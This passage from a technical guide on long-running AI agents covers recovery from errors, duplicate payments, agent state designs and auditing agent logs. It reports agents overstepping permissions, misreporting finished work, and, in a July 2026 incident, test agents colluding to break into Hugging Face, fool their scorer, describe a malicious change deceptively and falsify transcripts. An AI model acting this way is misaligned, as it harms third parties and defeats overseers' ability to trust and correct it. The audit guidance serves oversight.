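Recovery has a large effect on long runs. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which a run without errors has a 3 percent chance of developing one at each step, and a run with an error has a 5 percent chance per step of failing for good. If agents never recover, about 10 percent of runs have avoided permanent failure after 100 steps. If they have a 25 percent chance of recovering at each step, the share rises to about 60 percent.

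Actual recovery rates are low. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) placed 12 models at 129 points just after an agent had made a real error and let them read the history. For a complete recovery, the model had to correct the error, finish the task, damage nothing else and, if there was a user, tell them about the error.

The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recovered completely in 16 percent of cases without help. Telling it which step was wrong did not change that overall rate, but giving it a repair plan raised the rate to 27 percent. The plan described the error and, where the researchers had found one, a tested way to undo it. Across all 12 models, a plan raised the average rate from 2 to 5 percent. Ten of them were open-weight models, so these averages are weak evidence about the strongest current models. Still, a developer who has worked out what the error changed should give the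 agent that information as well as the number of the faulty step.

An agent can finish a task without repairing the damage it caused. In simulated personal apps, 40 of the 84 runs that passed the task's own test left the original error in place, in some cases a duplicate payment. Some errors could not be repaired. In all nine cases where Dokme and colleagues could pinpoint when repair became impossible, it was at the wrong action itself, so only a check before such an action can help.

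### A payment made twice

Suppose the warehouse agent has to pay a carrier $500 for invoice 881. The scaffold saves a checkpoint at step 70. At step 71 the agent sends the payment and the bank carries it out, but the scaffold crashes before it can save the bank's reply. It restarts from step 70, where the invoice is still unpaid, and the model requests the payment again:

| | First request | Request after the restart |
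|---|---|---|
| Payee | carrier_3 | carrier_3 |
| Amount | $500 | $500 |
| Reference | 7f3a | c912 |
| Note | Freight, invoice 881 | Payment for invoice 881 |

An ordinary program would send the same request both times, and the bank would recognize the repeated reference. A language model rewrites the request each time and can choose a new reference or different wording. A duplicate check that compares exact text therefore misses the repeat, and the carrier receives $1,000.

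*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) reproduced this failure with a simulated bank and an agent running Qwen3-32B in Claude Code. The agent paid twice in all 10 runs restored from a checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The paper also found reports of repeated or leftover actions in 12 agent frameworks, none of which guarantees that an action happens exactly once.

The scaffold can prevent the second payment by writing an entry like this to its log before it sends the first:

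```
{
  "purpose": "pay invoice_881",
  "payee": "carrier_3",
  "amount": 500,
  "key": "invoice_881-payment_1",
  "status": "sent, result unknown"
}
```

The idempotency key lets the bank recognize a repeated request. After the restart, the scaffold finds the entry and resends the request with the same key. The bank returns the original result without paying again. The scaffold then marks the invoice as paid in the state record, so the model has no reason to request another payment.

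This works under three conditions:

- The scaffold makes the key from the invoice number and replaces any key the model invents.
- It saves the entry before sending the payment. If it waited for the reply, a crash in between would leave no trace of the payment.
- It keeps the entry outside the checkpoint, so that restoring the agent doesn't erase it.

The bank needs a similar precaution. *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (2026) recommends saving the key, the cost and the result in one operation, so that a retry always finds the earlier outcome.

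When an action has no invoice number to build a key from, Zheng and colleagues propose that a model compare the new request with the log, ignoring differences in references and times but not in payee or amount. They have not yet tested this. The model could mistake a genuine second payment of $500 for a repeat, so a number that identifies the action's purpose is safer.

### When the agent can't tell what happened

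If the bank doesn't accept keys, the agent can look at the list of past payments before it retries. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with nine models and six simulated services. The six strongest models usually checked first, but whether that helped depended on what had happened to the original request:

| Original request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| Carried out, but the reply never arrived | 0.5% |
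| Still on its way when the agent stopped waiting | 56% |
| Delivered twice by the network | 74% |

In the second case, the agent sees a timeout and then a list without the payment. It would see the same thing if the request had never arrived, so retrying could pay the invoice twice and not retrying could leave it unpaid. Li proves that no amount of checking solves this unless the agent knows the longest time a request can take. If that time is Δ and new payments take λ to appear in the list, the agent has to wait Δ + λ after sending the request before it checks.

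When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, a rule of waiting an hour gave the right result in 84 percent of runs, and runs took 50 simulated minutes on average. When every service accepted keys and the scaffold attached them, 94 percent of runs gave the right result, and the average time fell to 1.5 simulated minutes. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key caused a duplicate.

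Keys help only if the service recognizes them. Sah and colleagues tested two small Llama models on 12 tasks, and simple retries after a lost reply caused duplicates in 53 percent of runs. Adding keys to every request only lowered that to 45 percent, because just three of the services used them. When a service doesn't use keys, the scaffold should ask a person before repeating an action it can't verify. The scaffold can't rely on the agent's own report, because agents in Li's test reported the task as complete in 90 percent of the runs with a duplicate.

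### Recovery in each design

A history-only agent can reread what it did, and some evidence suggests that this helps. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) had computer-operating agents take over their own failed runs, with only the latest 20 screenshots visible. Judging from the published rates, Claude Opus 4.8 recovered from 15 of 51 errors when it took over immediately, 3 of 16 after 15 steps, 2 of 11 after 20 steps, and none of 7 after 25 steps, when the screenshot of the error was no longer visible. None of the six models recovered in any of the 180 cases at 25 steps.

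The strong models have few of those cases, and recovery was already declining while the screenshot was still available. Having the history is also far from enough, because the agents in *SecondChance* had it and rarely recovered.

The same history can lead an agent to repeat its mistake, as the earlier experiments on copied errors and inherited goals showed. *AgentRewind* reports a similar effect during recovery, where success was 22 points lower when the scaffold restored the files but left the failed attempt in the context.

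A state-only agent is cheap to restart because its prompt is short, as the earlier cost example showed for an expired cache. The cost in that example is calculated from list prices and excludes any repairs.

The restart also reloads any wrong entry in the record. If the record contains "order_18: cancelled", nothing else in the prompt shows that the customer wrote 81. In Lidayan and colleagues' games, models that worked from their own written beliefs carried errors forward in this way. *StateWise* (2026) reports possible cases in real coding runs, where old records kept influencing actions despite conflicting evidence. It proposes checking the records that a decision depends on before the agent acts.

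In SKILL.state's recovery test, the state-only agent corrected itself immediately, but only after it received an alert about the change. None of these experiments restarts all three designs from the same undetected wrong entry, so it is plausible but not directly tested that a state-only agent would keep the error longest. If the agent's scaffold kept a full log, a developer can still find the customer's message at step 30 and correct the entry.

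## Auditing an agent from its log and its state record

Suppose a manager learns that the warehouse agent shipped item_12, worth $700, without asking first. The manager must now act as an overseer, a person or system that reviews an agent's actions. An overseer usually wants to know what the agent did, what it knew at the time, why it acted, and whether it was allowed to.

How much the manager can learn depends first on the design. This table assumes that the scaffold saved only the prompt for the step at which the item shipped:

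| Question | History-only | State-only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Every action since the last compaction | Only effects that the record has a field for | Every action since the last compaction |
| What did it know? | The whole history in the prompt | The record and the latest observation | Both, even if they disagree |
| Why did it act? | Its earlier reasoning, if the scaffold keeps it | Nothing, unless the record has a field for reasons | Its earlier reasoning, if the scaffold keeps it |
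| Was it allowed to? | The manager's messages, unless a summary dropped them | The permission entry, without the message behind it | The entry and, until a compaction, the messages |

### Checking one decision or a whole run

Some developers favour explicit state because it should make agents easier to audit. They have a good case when the audit covers a single decision. In the earlier cost example, the state-only prompt was 3,500 tokens, of which 2,000 were instructions that never changed. An overseer who already knows the instructions can read the remaining 1,100 or so words in around five minutes. The history-only prompt at step 200 was 102,000 tokens, or roughly 76,000 words, which would take about five hours to read.

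A short prompt also makes it easier to show that the agent lacked a fact. If the manager's withdrawal of permission isn't in those 1,100 words, the model didn't have it. A program can quickly search a long history for "item_12", but someone may have to read it to be sure that no message withdrew the permission without using that label.

An overseer can also inspect each change to the record separately. The manager can list every change to the permission entry and skip the rest of the run. If a program writes the record, as in Chittepu and colleagues' search, the overseer can read its update rules as well.

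The advantage mostly disappears when the overseer has to check the whole run. Over 200 steps, the state-only agent still received about 100,000 tokens of new text. The overseer has to compare each change to the record with that text to find out whether the change was right.

A prompt shows what the model received, which may differ from what it used. Zhang and colleagues' purchasing agent noted that its checklist marked a step as done, then repeated it.

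### When the agent writes its own record

An entry that the model wrote is a claim about what happened. The model may have written something false or left out something important. A bare value also doesn't show where it came from. If the record contains "large_orders_without_asking: true", the manager can't tell whether the model based it on a real message, a misreading or a guess.

In several experiments described earlier, agents misreported their own work, for example by reporting a task as complete after a duplicate payment or marking untested features as finished. Something had already gone wrong in all of these cases, so they don't show how often ordinary progress notes are wrong.

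Omissions are harder to notice because nothing in the record looks wrong. Navid (2025) gives a small example in *Automatic context compaction*, an Anthropic tutorial that runs a customer-service agent through five support tickets and prints the summary after each compaction. The first summary records that the agent told a customer the logistics team would verify a tracking number. The second still lists that ticket as complete but omits the tracking number and the promise.

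The agent could finish the remaining tickets without either, so the summary was reasonable for its purpose. But an overseer with only the second summary couldn't find out what the company had promised the customer.

### A log outside the prompt

Supporters of explicit state can reply that the model's record doesn't have to be the only one. The scaffold can keep a full log that the model never sees and link each state change to its source. For the move that took item_12 to shelf 7, the log entry might be:

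```
{
  "step": 3,
  "before": {"shelf_42": "item_12", "shelf_7": null},
  "after":  {"shelf_42": null, "shelf_7": "item_12"},
  "written_by": "program",
  "source": "warehouse reply at step 3: Moved.",
  "prompt": "saved copy, step 3"
}
```

With this log, the overseer can trace any entry in the record back to the message that caused it. The overseer would then reach nearly the same conclusions under all three designs about what the agent did and whether it was allowed to. The designs still differ in what the model was shown when it acted, so the log should include the exact prompt or enough information to rebuild it.

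*State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a conceptual paper without experiments, proposes a similar separation between the model and the audit trail. It argues that stronger models may propose fewer invalid changes, but someone still needs a durable record of their actions because those actions outlast any single context.

Logs take up little storage space. At about four characters per token, the new text from a 200-step run takes up less than half a megabyte. Saving every prompt in full takes about 3 megabytes for a state-only agent and about 42 for a history-only agent. A scaffold with an append-only history can avoid most of those 42 megabytes by storing each message once and rebuilding the prompts when needed.

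The model may also have to name a source message for each change it writes. If this adds ten tokens per step, it costs about 8 cents over 200 steps at Claude Fable 5.2's output price. A program can check that the named message exists, but a person or another model has to judge whether it supports the change.

Reviewing and protecting the log cost more than storing it. The log may contain customers' addresses, passwords and private messages, so the developer has to control who can read it and for how long.

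Even a complete log has limits:

- It contains only events that reached the scaffold, so it misses any move that nobody reported.
- The model's written reasoning is useful evidence about why it acted, but it can leave out what mattered, as it did with the fields that Chittepu and colleagues' agent needed but never mentioned.
- The log is only trustworthy if the agent can't change it. The scaffold should write it from outside the agent's workspace, under an account that the agent can't use.

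### Context that an overseer can't read

A developer who saves every prompt may still be unable to read parts of them. OpenAI's API can compact a conversation on the company's servers. According to OpenAI's documentation, the result is an encrypted item that carries forward earlier state and reasoning and is "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A sample response in the API reference shows a user's message in plain text next to the encrypted item, so some instructions may remain readable, but an overseer can't see what the encrypted item contains.

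Anthropic also compacts on its servers, but its summaries are readable, as Navid's example shows. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that Claude writes the summary and that developers can replace the default instructions with their own. The default prompt in *Compaction*, an older version of Anthropic's documentation, contains an instruction to write down anything that would help the model continue the task. It has no instruction to write an account that someone could later use to check the work.

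Other agents also differ in what they let users see of a compaction. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, a standard for connecting coding agents to editors, would have agents report compactions in a common format. According to the proposal, some agents provide a summary that users can read, while others provide only an encrypted result. The summary would be optional, so an editor could show that a compaction took place without showing what the model kept.

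Developers can copy each message to their own log before any compaction, so that the overseer can still read the original text. OpenAI lets them drop everything before the latest compaction item from later requests, but they don't have to delete it from the log. The overseer still can't tell which parts of the text survived in the encrypted version. If the overseer needs to know, the developer can have a model write a readable summary instead.

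Claude's reasoning is encrypted even when its summaries are not. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the interface returns the reasoning in blocks that nobody can read by inspecting a transcript. Anthropic does this to prevent others from using the reasoning to train competing models, and says the encryption also protects private information if a transcript leaks. An overseer who wants to know why the agent shipped item_12 therefore can't read the most direct evidence.

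The same protection complicates the test recommended earlier, in which a developer changes one thing in a saved prompt and runs the step again. On Claude Fable 5.2, the interface returns an error if anything before a reasoning block has changed. The developer can drop the affected blocks, but the model then runs without its earlier reasoning, so two things have changed. Adding a fact at the end of the prompt avoids this because the earlier text doesn't change. To test a correction to an old message, the developer should also run the original prompt without the same reasoning blocks and compare the two results.

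On most of the latest Claude models, an outside auditor also needs exact replays to run from the developer's own account or one linked to it. Only those accounts can use the reasoning blocks from the original run. If the auditor sends the transcript from any other account, the interface silently omits the reasoning from the model's input.

### How well reviewers find mistakes

An audit also depends on someone noticing the problem in the log. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, tested this on 1,000 runs in which agents answered research questions, used software tools or served simulated customers. Human experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as correct, neutral or wrong. A wrong step could be a misread result, invented evidence or a broken rule. Twenty models then labelled the same steps, including these:

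| Reviewer | Steps labelled correctly | Runs with the first error found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen3-30B, reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.3% | 37.5% |

The last column also counts runs that the model correctly labelled as error-free. Gemini was the best of the twenty, but in about a third of runs it still misidentified where the error started or whether there was one at all. Both Gemini and the best open model called too many steps correct. This is the more harmful bias for an audit, because a reviewer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes but won't look into a violation the model missed.

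People don't always agree on the labels either. Two experts gave the same label to 89.1 percent of the steps before they discussed their differences. They had seen suggestions from three models, which might have influenced them, so Fan and colleagues had a separate group label 100 of the runs without suggestions. Their labels matched the final ones on 84 percent of steps.

These runs were short, averaging about 3 to 16 agent steps depending on the task and outcome. If Gemini's accuracy stayed the same, it would mislabel about 37 steps in a 200-step run. It might well do worse, as TrajDebug did when it searched long coding runs for the critical error.

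Reviewers built on the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than any of these. But AgentProcessBench covers mistakes and broken rules in ordinary work, and a reviewer that finds those may still not notice when an agent tries to mislead it.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. The best public account of how investigators reconstructed such a case is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who worked at OpenAI for six days on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

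They relied mainly on the agents' shared messages and on transcripts of about 1,300 runs. They used timelines from the two companies for some technical details.

| Record | What it showed | Its gaps |
|---|---|---|
| More than 70,000 shared messages and files | Who asked for help, who gave out work and how discoveries spread | Messages sent through other channels, and proof of who wrote each message |
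| About 1,300 transcripts | Each agent's commands, their results and its reasoning | Small parts of most runs, the exact time of each action, and the true command where an agent had falsified an entry |

The shared messages showed how the agents were organized, which no single transcript could have shown. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the total while it was active. In a random sample of 30 runs, 9 agents had received work that traced back to that agent. The messages also showed that the agents first asked one another for help with their tasks, then divided up projects to cheat the test. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60 percent of the traffic was about the attack.

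The transcripts showed why the agents took part. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they wanted to fool the program that scored them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked, and stealing answers seems to have mattered less. Someone with only a list of commands would have seen agents downloading private data and might have concluded that they mainly wanted to steal answers.

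The agents' reasoning is also evidence of whether they thought the attack was allowed. They recognized that it was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. Some may have treated other agents' messages as instructions. A log should therefore record who sent each instruction and whether the sender had the authority to give it.

Neither record was easy to interpret alone. Wijk and colleagues first thought "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project. They learned only from further transcripts that it was part of an agent's name. Anyone on the message board could post under any name, and one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. With the fuller set of transcripts, the investigators could trace nearly any message to the run that produced it.

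Notes passed between agents had the same weakness as a state record without sources. The agent that started the message board handed its findings to a successor with more time left. After reading that someone had already inspected a piece of source code, the successor decided not to look at it again. That saved work but would also have carried forward any mistake in the notes.

Some agents gave false accounts of their actions. One submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository with a description that made it sound harmless. Others tampered with the transcripts themselves. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, some recorded commands were not the ones that had run. Investigators said the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out better-hidden tampering. Their automated search missed some cases, including one by the agent that had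 started the message board.

The best protection against a falsified log is a second record that the agent can't reach, such as the list of requests kept by the service that received them. It also helps to copy a log before agents can alter it. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it by 19 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, but an earlier copy would have shown whether they did.

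### Too much text for people to read

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits and produced more than a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators say they could not have done it in the time available without the agents.

The reviewing agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left out a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. These were also errors in agents' reports of their own work, though the agents had nothing obvious to hide.

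The reviewers also tended to take the side of the agents they were reading about. The one that summarized the malicious change to the Hugging Face repository didn't make clear that the change's description was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the summary may have made the behaviour sound too serious, because other agents had approved the change. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack and made up about 5 percent of the agents involved. The investigators didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

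Some of the results depended on how the investigators phrased the question. Their search for agents that had shown an interest in tampering with their transcripts found at least 20 percent under a narrow definition, while earlier searches with looser criteria found about 50 percent. A percentage from an automated review is hard to interpret without the definition and some examples of what counted.

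Two of their checks would work in smaller audits to measure how far the evidence can be trusted before anyone draws conclusions from it. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one, which showed that their transcripts covered well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. They also obtained the exact times of 20 actions to test their method for estimating the times of the rest.

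An overseer who uses a model as a reviewer should require it to quote the passage that supports each finding, so that a person can look it up. Using a different model from the one under review also makes sense, although nobody has shown how much this helps in logs of this length.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Some developers will have to keep logs by law. The EU's AI Act sets three relevant duties for high-risk systems:

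- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it works.
- Article 19 requires the provider, the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose. The minimum is six months, unless another law sets a different rule.
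- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, the organization that uses the system, for logs under its control.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that they will apply to stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. They will apply to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry.

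An agent that only tracks stock is probably not a high-risk system. If it also rates workers' performance or assigns tasks based on their individual behavior, it may fall into the employment category.

These articles don't specifically require a developer to store prompts, state changes or model reasoning. A log that meets the minimum may therefore have too little detail to explain a decision, and a developer who keeps only encrypted compaction items will have little to show an inspector. Data-protection law can also limit how long a company keeps personal details, so it helps to store customers' names and addresses separately from the events.

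### An audit of one warehouse run

For the warehouse, an audit compares the log, the changes to the state record, and the actual shelves. The following procedure assumes the scaffold saved a full log and the stock list from the start of the run.

1. Pause the agent and copy the log, the state record and the warehouse software's own list of commands. Record the time, and stop anyone from moving stock until someone has counted it.
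2. Check that the log is complete. Every step should have a number, a saved prompt, a command and a reply. Its Store, Move and Ship commands should match the warehouse software's list.
3. Work out where each item should be. Start from the opening stock and apply only the changes that the warehouse confirmed. Do this with a program that doesn't read the agent's state record.
4. Count the actual shelves, without showing the counter the expected result.
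5. Compare the three results. For each mismatch, go back to the last step at which they agreed and read the prompt, the reply and the state change that followed.
6. Check every shipment against the permissions in force at that step. Use the manager's settings or original messages as evidence, since the agent's permission entry may be wrong.
7. Read a random sample of the remaining steps, including some where everything matches.

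The comparison in step 5 might look like this:

| Shelf | Calculated from the log | State record | Actual shelf | What to investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Empty | Empty | Empty | Nothing about the location |
| 9 | Empty | item_31 | Empty | Why the record lists an item that the warehouse refused |
| 15 | item_40 | item_40 | Empty | Whether a worker took the item without reporting it |
| 21 | item_55 | Empty | item_55 | Which state change deleted the entry |
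| 30 | Empty | item_60 | item_60 | Why the log has no entry for the delivery |

The physical count is necessary because comparing only the log and the state record would miss the loss on shelf 15, where the two match. On shelf 30 the agent's record is right and the log is wrong, so the auditor should search for other events missing from the log.

The sample in step 7 can be small if the problem is common. If a share p of steps break a rule, the chance that a random sample of n steps includes at least one of them is about

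1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of steps contain violations, a random sample of 59 steps has a 95 percent chance of including at least one. If 1 percent do, the sample must have about 300 steps, which is more than many runs contain. Sampling therefore suits frequent, minor faults, and only if the reviewer can recognize them. A program should check every action that the agent can't undo, such as a shipment or a payment.

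Shelf 7 passed the comparison because item_12 did leave the warehouse, but the shipment still fails step 6. The manager had withdrawn permission for large orders at step 60, and the agent shipped the item at step 120 without asking. The saved prompt for step 120 shows what needs fixing. If a summary dropped the withdrawal, the developer has to change how the scaffold preserves permissions. If the withdrawal was in the prompt, the scaffold should block commands that ship large orders without permission.
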